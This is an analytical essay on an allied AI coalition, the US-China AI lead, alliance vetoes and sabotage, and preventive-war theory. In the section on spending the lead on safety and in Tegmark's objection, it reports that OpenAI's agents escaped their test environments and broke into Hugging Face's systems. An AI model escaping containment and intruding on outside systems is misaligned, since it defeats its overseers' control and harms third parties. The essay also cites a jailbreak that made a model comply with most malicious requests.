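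Countries that host an ally's data centres could ask for the kind of control that Britain obtained over American bases in the early 1950s, when the two governments agreed to decide jointly on their use in an emergency. In 1986 Ronald Reagan had to ask Margaret Thatcher before sending bombers from England to attack Libya. She agreed, while France refused to let them cross its airspace. Data centres are harder to monitor than bombers, which a government can see take off. A host can cut off a data centre's electricity, but without a right of inspection it would not know when to, because it cannot tell whether the centre is being used to design medicines or plan a cyberattack.

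### Sabotage at a data centre

Imagine a small European country that belongs to both NATO and the coalition. Explosions destroy the transformers at a data centre there, where an American company is training its next model. Nobody dies, but replacing the transformers will take a year. Intelligence agencies think there is a 70 percent chance that China ordered the attack, but the saboteurs were hired through intermediaries and might have been working for Russia or a criminal group.

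The host wants to know who attacked the site, have it repaired and avoid a second attack. It may prefer to call the attack "an incident" for as long as it can, because naming China would create pressure to respond. But if it seems too timid, the American company may rebuild elsewhere, and the host would lose the jobs and its bargaining power.

The leader has lost time on the model and has dozens of similar sites to protect. It fears that an unanswered attack will invite more. It may be reluctant to show allies its best evidence, since that could reveal how it spies on China, but without that evidence they have to take its word. A distant member with no data centres has lost nothing so far. It wants the coalition to deter attacks, but it exports to China and would rather leave the deterrence to other members.

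The table gives each of them illustrative stakes in a retaliatory cyberattack on China. The host gains less because China might strike it again. Retaliating is worthwhile when the probability that China is guilty exceeds loss / (gain + loss).

| | Gain if China was responsible | Loss if it was not | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Host | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Distant member | 2 | 18 | 90% |

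When investigators are 70 percent certain that China was responsible for the attack, only the leader wants to retaliate, even though all three governments believe the same intelligence and want to deter China. The leader could persuade the host by promising to defend it against a second attack, or by waiting until investigators are more certain.

**Does the mutual-defence clause apply?** NATO's clause covers an "armed attack". *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) uses the same trigger in its definition of the duty of collective defence. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force. Explosives on a member's territory come closer to that threshold than a computer virus would, but with no deaths and an unknown culprit, allies that wanted to stay out would have a reasonable argument that the clause did not apply. NATO has said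 since 2016 that hybrid attacks, which combine means such as sabotage and hacking, could trigger the clause. Its members would have to agree that this one did, and even then they would not have to respond with force.

They would probably choose consultations and more patrols. When hackers crippled Albanian government services in 2022, Albania blamed Iran and considered invoking the clause, but broke off diplomatic relations instead. Two months after the hack, explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea without killing anyone. NATO called it sabotage and increased its naval presence. Many people in the West suspected Russia at first, but German prosecutors later issued warrants for Ukrainians. Governments that had retaliated against Russia in the first week might have punished the wrong country.

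If the host were the United Arab Emirates, it would have no such clause to invoke. Amodei's principle that members should defend each other "from adversaries' AI" might cover an attack by autonomous drones, but not one by two men with explosives that did the same damage. After drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in 2019, the United States blamed Iran and sent air defences, but it did not strike back. Saudi Arabia had no defence treaty with the United States, and Yemen's Houthi movement had claimed the attack.

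### Military AI and decisions among allies

In the example, the governments have weeks to argue. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that military AI would often leave them far less time. In one American exercise, a satellite detected a simulated enemy ship, the network automatically sent another sensor to identify it, and AI helped choose a destroyer to attack it. A single country has to decide quickly whether to fire, but an alliance also has to reach agreement before targets such as missile launchers or submarines move out of sight.

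Allies may also differ in how much they trust AI. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of people in Japan and 17 percent in South Korea said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. An officer who doubts an AI system's warning cannot question the system as he could a human analyst. An enemy could exploit that doubt by releasing a fake video of an allied leader threatening to withdraw, or by corrupting the data that one poorly protected member feeds into a shared system.

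The coalition would also face operational problems. Some members would have no military AI to contribute, just as some NATO members had few precision bombs in the Kosovo war of 1999. To train a common system, members might have to hand over raw intelligence, which reveals exactly what their sensors can and cannot detect. Governments also fear that allies will misuse intelligence, as Turkey may have done by using intelligence shared for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces.

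Allies have since made more progress on operations than this list suggests. In 2023 the AUKUS countries flew a joint swarm of drones, exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight, an approach that can require less sharing of raw data. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the American system for finding targets in sensor data. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, call it a flagship element of the alliance's surveillance and reconnaissance programme. Members that could not have built such a system can now use it. Members that see the same picture may agree faster, but they may also all make the same mistake. A few would need enough analysts and sensors of their own to notice the error.

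Past practice offers less evidence about decisions to escalate. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down under rules that governments had agreed beforehand, and ambassadors consulted afterwards. That worked because the drones were over allied territory and shooting them down killed nobody. If an AI system warned that China was about to disperse its missile launchers, allies would face a much harder choice, of a kind they have not yet had to make together.

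### What a veto would cost in time

Allied vetoes have prevented dangerous mistakes. In June 1999 Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo ahead of NATO's peacekeepers. The alliance's American commander, Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways. Mike Jackson, the British general on the ground, refused to risk a clash with Russia, and London supported him. The Russians soon joined the peacekeeping force.

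Bosnia shows the opposite danger, that requiring joint approval for force can delay it when it is needed. Under a "dual key" arrangement, both the United Nations and NATO had to approve air strikes. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica repeatedly asked for air support as Bosnian Serb forces advanced. By the time two aircraft dropped bombs, the town was falling, and the attackers went on to murder about 8,000 men and boys. Governments then simplified the approvals, and NATO began a sustained bombing campaign in August.

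Suppose one in ten proposed retaliations would be a mistake that does 100 units of harm, and allies with a veto would stop half of these mistakes. The veto would then prevent an average of 5 units of harm per proposal. It would also delay the nine in ten retaliations that are justified, so it is worth having if each delay does less than about 5.6 units of harm. If the allies would also wrongly block a tenth of the justified retaliations, each with a benefit of 30 units, the limit falls to about 2.8.

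Waiting a week to retaliate for the sabotaged data centre would probably do less harm than that, because the damage is done and the transformers will take a year to replace anyway. Waiting even ten minutes to intercept incoming missiles could do far more. The coalition could therefore let commanders shoot down whatever is attacking a member, but require the host's consent before anyone retaliates from its territory or on its behalf. A deadline would limit the delay. NATO already uses a "silence procedure" for many decisions, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a set time.

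A veto gives China one more government to threaten or bribe, and a rival that expects the host to block retaliation may think sabotage is safe. The leader could also bypass the veto by acting from its own territory. Thatcher could have stopped American bombers from leaving British bases to attack Libya in 1986, but a small host can't stop a cyberattack launched from Maryland, even if China retaliates against the host.

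## The transition period: how long the lead lasts and who can see it

Allies can bargain over vetoes and access only while the coalition is still building its lead. Estimates of the United States' current lead range from almost nothing to about two years, largely because people use "lead" to mean different things.

The lead in models is the time a rival needs to match the leader's best current model. The lead in compute is the leader's advantage in chips and data centres, usually given as a ratio. The lead in military use is how much sooner the leader's armed forces can start using a capability than a rival's can. Conversion time is how long it takes to turn chips into a better model, or a better model into something armed forces can use.

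### Models: about seven months

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many AI tests into a single index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025, but more recent estimates are similar. In July 2026, Chris McGuire put the gap at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

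Other publications report that the gap has almost closed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which in March found the same 2.7 percent American lead that Elbaum cites. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent in October. These figures compare scores, and a small difference in scores can take months to close. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 6 percent below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a few weeks earlier. But it scored no better than OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so the 6 percent gap represented more than seven months of work.

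A general index can also hide large gaps in the skills that matter to an army. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3, probably the best Chinese model at the time. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and K3 turned none. McGuire reads the assessment as putting K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, so for some kinds of attack six months can separate a state that has the capability from one that does not.

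### Compute: a ratio of seven or more to one

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is based on satellite images, the power that the visible cooling equipment could support, company disclosures and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. That would be growth of 74 percent in more than a year, whereas the world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold every year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

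Wang puts the ratio of total American to Chinese compute at about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an October essay for Forethought, uses nine to one, and Anthropic cites a study that expects about 11 to one if Washington tightens its controls. If China's compute also grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach today's American level after ln(ratio)/ln(3.3) years.

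| Comparison | American advantage | Months for China to reach today's American level |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Frequency, whole countries | 7 to 1 | 20 |
| Parrack, whole countries | 9 to 1 | 22 |
| Anthropic, with tighter controls | 11 to 1 | 24 |
| Cottier and Bye, single data centres | 14 to 1 | 27 |

China would take longer to catch up if it had to rely on its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, the same share that Anthropic cites for 2026. The main constraint now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply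 of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

### Why two years of compute is worth seven months of models

Research speed grows more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate the American lead should grow by 0.9 months every month. A seven-month lead would reach 12 months in about half a year and 24 months in about a year and a half.

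The lead hasn't grown like that. McGuire's estimate for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's average since 2023. Distillation, smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres would explain this. So would the advantage of being a follower, who can read published research and already knows what works.

In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that democracies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", but said governments would have to stop chip smuggling and the use of offshore data centres, restrict chipmaking tools further and disrupt distillation. How much these measures would achieve depends on which of these explanations matters more. If those leaks have kept the lead short, closing them could plausibly extend it to about 12 months by 2028. Tighter controls would achieve less if the lead is short because following is easier than leading. The November rules on rented chips are too recent to test Anthropic's estimate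 of what policy could do.

Automated research could make all these figures obsolete. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Its forecasters all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest timeline gave only a 50 percent chance of automated researchers before 2029. Forecasts that move this much at once may move back, but governments would be unwise to plan only for the slower case.

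If AI made research five times as fast, a seven-month lead would represent as much progress as 35 months does today. The lead could become decisive without getting longer. Chinese laboratories would presumably automate their research too, but they would start later and have far fewer chips to run their artificial researchers on. The coalition would also have less time to reach agreements among its members. If allies spent a year negotiating access to a model, AI would advance as much in that year as it does in five years today.

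### From a better model to a military advantage

No index covers military use of AI the way Epoch AI's index covers models. Anthropic thinks a regime could field a new capability in targeting, hacking or swarm coordination in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, which needs little beyond the model and a target, but a drone swarm also needs drones, trained operators and commanders willing to rely on it.

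For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior security officials on behalf of OpenAI, and many of the officials considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. The paper also imagines AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had deployed, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace. The leader would know how to find submarines but would still be building ones designed before it had that knowledge.

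A country's lead in military use equals its lead in models, plus the time its rival takes to put a capability into service, minus the time it takes itself. If the United States is seven months ahead in models but takes 24 months to field a capability, while China takes 15, China fields it two months earlier. With an 18-month lead in models, the United States would field it nine months before China. Anthropic partly accepts this point, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's to coordinate unmanned vehicles.

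### Four phases, if anyone can tell them apart

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases in *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes asks what each government would face if AGI arrived, without predicting when it will. In the first phase, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to achieving it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do.

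The transition period covers the first two phases and probably much of the third. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. A state that had just built AGI could therefore alarm its rivals before it was much stronger than them.

Stokes also warns that the phases may blur if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". Washington might think that both sides were still years away while Beijing believed the Americans were months from success. Each government would then act sensibly for the phase it thought it was in. Even the leader might not know the actual phase, because companies can learn what a model can do only by testing it, and may miss some of its abilities.

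False alarms would be common. Suppose the leader has a 5 percent chance of being on the cusp in a given quarter, and a rival's intelligence service raises the alarm 80 percent of the time when this is true and 10 percent of the time when it is not. When the service raises the alarm, the chance that the leader is on the cusp is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent. The service would also miss one real case in five. Better intelligence would help, and CNAS wants the United States to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models.

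In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that if the danger comes mainly from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, getting through it faster could make the world more stable. That depends on how much acceleration raises the annual risk. In the earlier example, a 5 percent annual risk came to about 23 percent over five years. A two-year period with a 12 percent annual risk would have the same total. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that rapid development is already driving companies to cut corners.

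In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the exact date matter less. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it stems from the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to make the AI industry more resilient, following the example of the Cold War superpowers, which made their forces harder to destroy. A state that expects to survive being second has less reason to panic about a false alarm.

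### What outsiders can see

Compute is the easiest of these quantities to observe, because anyone can buy satellite images like those Cottier and Bye used. Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like banks' customer checks. Outsiders can test a model only after its developer releases it, and armed forces keep their systems secret.

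A Chinese analyst can therefore see the data centres most clearly, and that is where the United States is furthest ahead. Someone who saw only the data centres might conclude that the coalition was two years ahead, when its best public models were seven months ahead and its armed forces were perhaps not ahead at all. The analyst could also underestimate the lead, because an important capability might exist only in a model that nobody outside one company has used.

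### A secret announced in public

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed such a case. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

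The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. On 2 December the National Security Agency had called for a faster move to those standards. Both companies now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

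By the next morning, *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026) had summarised the statement for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, including the fact that the methods and dates were secret. Chinese cryptographers now know that the weaknesses exist, which makes looking for them worthwhile. Two companies found them separately, so luck probably had little to do with it, and other laboratories with comparable models could repeat the work. Because the new standards are safe, the cryptographers can also direct their search towards the older systems those standards replace.

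They could put a lower bound on what America's unreleased models can do, but not an upper bound. They had some warning of the lower bound, because in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two earlier results: an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

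Beijing may worry more about the missing dates than about the missing mathematics. Chinese officials do not know how long Washington has had the information, whether it allows a practical attack, or whether American intelligence has used it against them. Switching to new cryptography would not protect messages already intercepted and stored.

Washington would struggle to reassure them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about the July findings, explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. A subtler improvement is harder to verify, because even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right theorem. A government could therefore show that it had a working attack by forging a signature for a key that someone else had chosen, but it has no similar way to show that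 it lacks one.

Allies use much of the same cryptography and have some of the same questions. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Any ally that wasn't briefed learned about the weakness at the same time as China. It could reasonably wonder whether the Americans had been reading its messages before then, because press reports in 2013 revealed that the NSA had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

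The announcement is also some evidence of restraint. The US government urged everyone to adopt cryptography that would make the flaws useless against future messages, whereas an intelligence service that wanted only to exploit them would have kept quiet. The government may also have expected the secret to get out soon. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". A rival seven months behind would have models capable of the same discovery by about the middle of 2027, when the two companies expect to finish protecting themselves.

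### Spending the lead on safety

A leader that is well ahead can stop to test or fix a dangerous system without being overtaken. Anthropic makes this argument in favor of a larger lead. It says that if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

Parrack argues that the United States can already run frontier research below full speed without falling behind China. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that effort with about 6 percent of its own and have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. Rushing also causes delays. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled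 release have since delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced a small experiment of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend). It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

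That is about 1 percent of a seven-month lead, so delays like this pose little danger to the American position. But if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time, the rest of the world gets little extra time to prepare. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used them to fix a serious flaw in its own model.

A national lead is hard to use because it belongs to several competing companies. One that pauses for six months may lose its customers to an American rival long before China catches up. To use the whole lead, the companies would have to slow down together, probably under US government rules. Theft could also eliminate the lead overnight. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state could steal a model's weights or the ideas behind it, and would use some of the time gained to improve security.

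### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark objects to the entente in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that the winner of the race would lose along with everyone else because companies are much closer to building AI that surpasses humans than to knowing how to control it. He wants governments to impose binding safety standards on their own AI companies and develop only tools that people can control. He argues that each government could do this out of self-interest, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to be replaced by a machine.

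Supporters of a lead reply that American restraint would not stop China, and that Chinese developers have been less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are better evidence about misuse by people than about losing control of AI. The escape of OpenAI's agents suggests that American companies have trouble with control too.

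Who is right depends on how long it would take to learn to control such systems. If the extra time needed is equally likely to be anything from zero to five years, a leader that spent a seven-month lead entirely on this work would have a 12 percent chance of succeeding before its rival caught up. With a 24-month lead, the chance would be 40 percent. Anthropic's case for a longer lead looks strong on these assumptions. If the work takes ten years, or if nobody can control such systems at all, Tegmark is right that the lead makes little difference. A leader that used all 24 months for safety would also have no lead left to turn into military superiority.

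## Why a rival might attack before the lead is complete

A longer lead would give the coalition more time to make its AI safe, but it would also give China a stronger reason to act before the coalition had finished building that lead. Research on the causes of war helps explain when that reason would be strong enough for China to attack, and why the coalition might be unable to talk China out of an attack that both would regret.

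### Why states fight when a settlement would be cheaper

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that would leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Both therefore expect 40 from war, so any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments that understand this still fail to agree.

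One reason a rival might attack early is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and may gain by bluffing or keeping quiet. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its leaders knew better than the Russians how good their army was, but explaining how they planned to win would have made it harder to win. The United States would have the same difficulty if an unreleased model had found flaws in Chinese military networks, because a demonstration would impress Beijing but also show it what to repair.

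The other reason is a commitment problem, like the one the leader has with its own allies. The two sides may agree about who is stronger and what each wants, but one is rising, and the other does not believe it will keep to today's terms once it can demand better ones. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

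Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that AI makes this problem unusually severe. A country that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and military cooperation, but if it had a decisive strategic advantage, other countries could no longer punish it effectively.

### When a declining rival attacks

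*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. In the paper's model, two states divide something valuable every year, and either can fight to secure a share of it permanently. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one year than the two sides together save by avoiding war. The rising state can offer its rival everything this year, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less next year than it could then take by force.

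Suppose everything in dispute between China and the coalition is worth 1 a year. China would win a war now with probability *w*, and the war would cause it lasting losses worth *c* a year. If China waits until next year, it expects its probability of winning to fall by *D*. As in the technology-denial example, δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year.

An attack now is worth *w* − *c* a year to China. If it waits, the most the coalition can give it this year is everything in dispute. One year makes up a share 1 − δ of the value of all future years, so that offer is worth 1 − δ. From next year on, a coalition that drives a hard bargain leaves China only what it could then get by fighting, which is *w* − *D* − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. China therefore attacks if

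*w* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, *w* − *D* − *c*).

With *w* = 0.5, *c* = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 − *D*). Attacking is better once *D* exceeds about 0.09, so a fall in China's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent would be enough. If *c* is 0.45 instead, attacking is worth only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 China gets from this year's concessions alone, so China waits however much strength it expects to lose.

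The speed of a decline in China's chance of winning a war matters as much as its size. If that chance fell by 0.12 over four years, at 0.03 a year, the coalition could offer China enough concessions each year to prevent an attack. If automated research caused the same decline in one year, China would attack.

The example is pessimistic in assuming that the coalition later takes all it can get. Powell's condition instead uses the most the coalition could credibly leave to China. If the coalition would also lose 0.3 a year from a war, it could credibly leave China *w* − *D* + 0.3, and no value of *D* would then make an attack worthwhile. But a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage would be certain to win with almost no losses, so it could not credibly promise China anything. Waiting would then be worth only this year's 0.1 to China, and China would attack.

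An advantage from striking first would add to the danger. A state that holds its fire gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as another shift in power. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 30 percent of the value in dispute by fighting. If striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 60 percentage points, every peaceful division would leave at least one side preferring to attack. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, but a smaller advantage still leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep. AI that could disable an opponent's networks in the first hour might create such an advantage.

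### What allies add to the danger and to the deterrent

Whether China faces the lower or the higher cost of war could depend on America's allies. Suppose a war against the United States alone would cost China 0.3 a year, and allied retaliation would raise that to 0.45. The allies could retaliate by closing their markets, sending forces or letting American bombers use their bases. The table shows how China's choice changes with how likely it thinks retaliation is.

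| Chance that allies retaliate | China's expected cost of war | Loss of strength that makes attack pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | More than 0.089 |
| 50% | 0.375 | More than 0.097 |
| 60% | 0.39 | More than 0.099 |
| 70% | 0.405 | None |
| 100% | 0.45 | None |

If China thinks the chance that the allies will keep their promises is above two-thirds, no loss of strength justifies an attack, but below that threshold the promises barely affect its calculation. A quarrel that lowered China's estimate from 70 to 60 percent could therefore undo the deterrent. A real government would not calculate so precisely, but a coalition that looks only fairly united may get much less protection than its members think.

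Pooling resources, by contrast, can give China more reason to attack. If the United States built its lead alone, China might lose 0.05 of its strength in a year, too little to justify an attack. Allied chips, machines and data centres might raise that loss to 0.12. China would still be deterred if it expected the allies to retaliate together, but it might attack if it expected them to stay out. The most dangerous arrangement is one in which countries build the lead together without committing to defend one another, and Pax Silica comes close to this.

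Separate US defence treaties with Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries should raise China's estimate, while public quarrels, such as the one in June 2026 over access to Anthropic's models, should lower it. Technology denial also leaves China with less trade to lose in a war.

### How far power would shift, and who could tell

Fearon himself doubts that *D* would be large. In an essay for Perry World House, he argues that AI is unlikely to let any state conquer a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons turned great-power conflicts from wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and still cannot safely invade it. A disarming first strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. A country that feared one could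 move its missile submarines into a large lake, such as Qinghai in China, where enemy forces hunting them could not reach. It could also hide bombs inside the attacker's territory, though that would create its own dangers.

Fearon accepts that AI might help an army seize territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. But in the model, *c* is the cost of war relative to the value of what is in dispute, so the same war has a higher *c* when less is at stake. If he is right, *D* is small when a state's survival is at stake and *c* is high when it isn't, and either makes attack less attractive.

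Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same collection, replies that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions under which such beliefs might lead to war. Drawing on their research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks in his newsletter, Import AI, whether teaching policymakers about the power of advanced AI could itself make an attack more likely. Amodei's public call for "robust military superiority" raises the same question.

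In the example with the lower cost of war, a loss of 0.2 would leave China with nothing to gain from fighting later. If China is unsure whether that loss is coming, its expected loss passes the threshold when it thinks the chance is above 44 percent. Delaney puts the chance that superintelligence in one country would bring a decisive advantage above 50 percent. A reader who had investigated the question put it below 10 percent in the comments. China would attack if it agreed with Delaney's estimate, but would wait if it agreed with the reader's.

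Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added this kind of uncertainty to the theory in a 2014 paper. They argued that shifts in power fast enough to cause war usually result from a government's decision, such as to build a nuclear weapon. If a rival could see that decision immediately, the threat of attack would deter the government from building the weapon, and there would be no war. War becomes possible when the government hopes to finish in secret, or when the rival mistakes something harmless for a weapons programme.

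AI fits this description well. In the earlier example of an intelligence alarm, the chance that the leader was about to succeed was 30 percent after one warning, too low for China to attack. A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise it to 77 percent. China would then attack, and there would be a 23 percent chance that it had started a war over a breakthrough that was not about to happen.

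*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in the standard models the rising side keeps the peace because it gains by waiting. That should restrain the coalition while it is ahead. But if China began to overtake it, China would gain by waiting and the coalition would have an incentive to attack. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has suggested that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China were about to reach AGI first.

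### Sabotage in place of war

Instead of waiting or going to war, China could sabotage the coalition's AI development, for example by corrupting a training run or bribing an engineer, and hope that nobody could prove it. Suppose China values a year's delay to the coalition's lead at 0.4 and would count retaliation as a loss of 0.5 on the same scale. If sabotage had an even chance of causing that delay, China would gain 0.2 on average before accounting for retaliation. Sabotage would then be worthwhile as long as the chance that the coalition identifies China and retaliates is below 40 percent.

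The coalition's cohesion matters here too, because a saboteur who leaves some doubt about who was responsible may escape punishment even though most governments suspect the right country, as in the example of the bombed transformers.

Retaliating in kind may not deter China either. Mueller compares the exchange to chess, where a losing player may trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Destroying a Chinese data centre for every American one would hurt China, but the exchange would still improve its position in the race if the American centres mattered more. He adds that attacks small enough to conceal may do limited damage, and that spare capacity in allied countries would reduce the damage further. But members have to protect many weak points, and must pay for that protection before they know whether anyone will attack.

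Another drawback of sabotage for the rival is that its effects may be temporary. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem that caused it. A damaged data centre can reopen, and the coalition will then be as threatening as before and probably more hostile. A delay would help China most if it used the time to catch up. The American lead in models is about seven months, so a six-month setback could give China nearly enough time to do so.

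### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a training-data company. The three argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Sabotaging such a project is easier than protecting it, so each side would expect the other to disable any attempt and would hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

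The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would find out what a project was doing, and then hackers or insiders would quietly degrade its training so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that failed, the attacker could openly disrupt cooling or power supplies, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building underground would offer some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as normal construction. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

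On this view, a coalition that openly sought a decisive advantage would never benefit from it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a government project to build superintelligence in the American desert because China could see it from space and would act before Washington could dictate terms.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and collects objections to each. The first is that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. China has good spies, and the transition to superintelligence would probably take months or years, which would give them time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. Others may trust their nuclear weapons to protect them whatever the Americans build.

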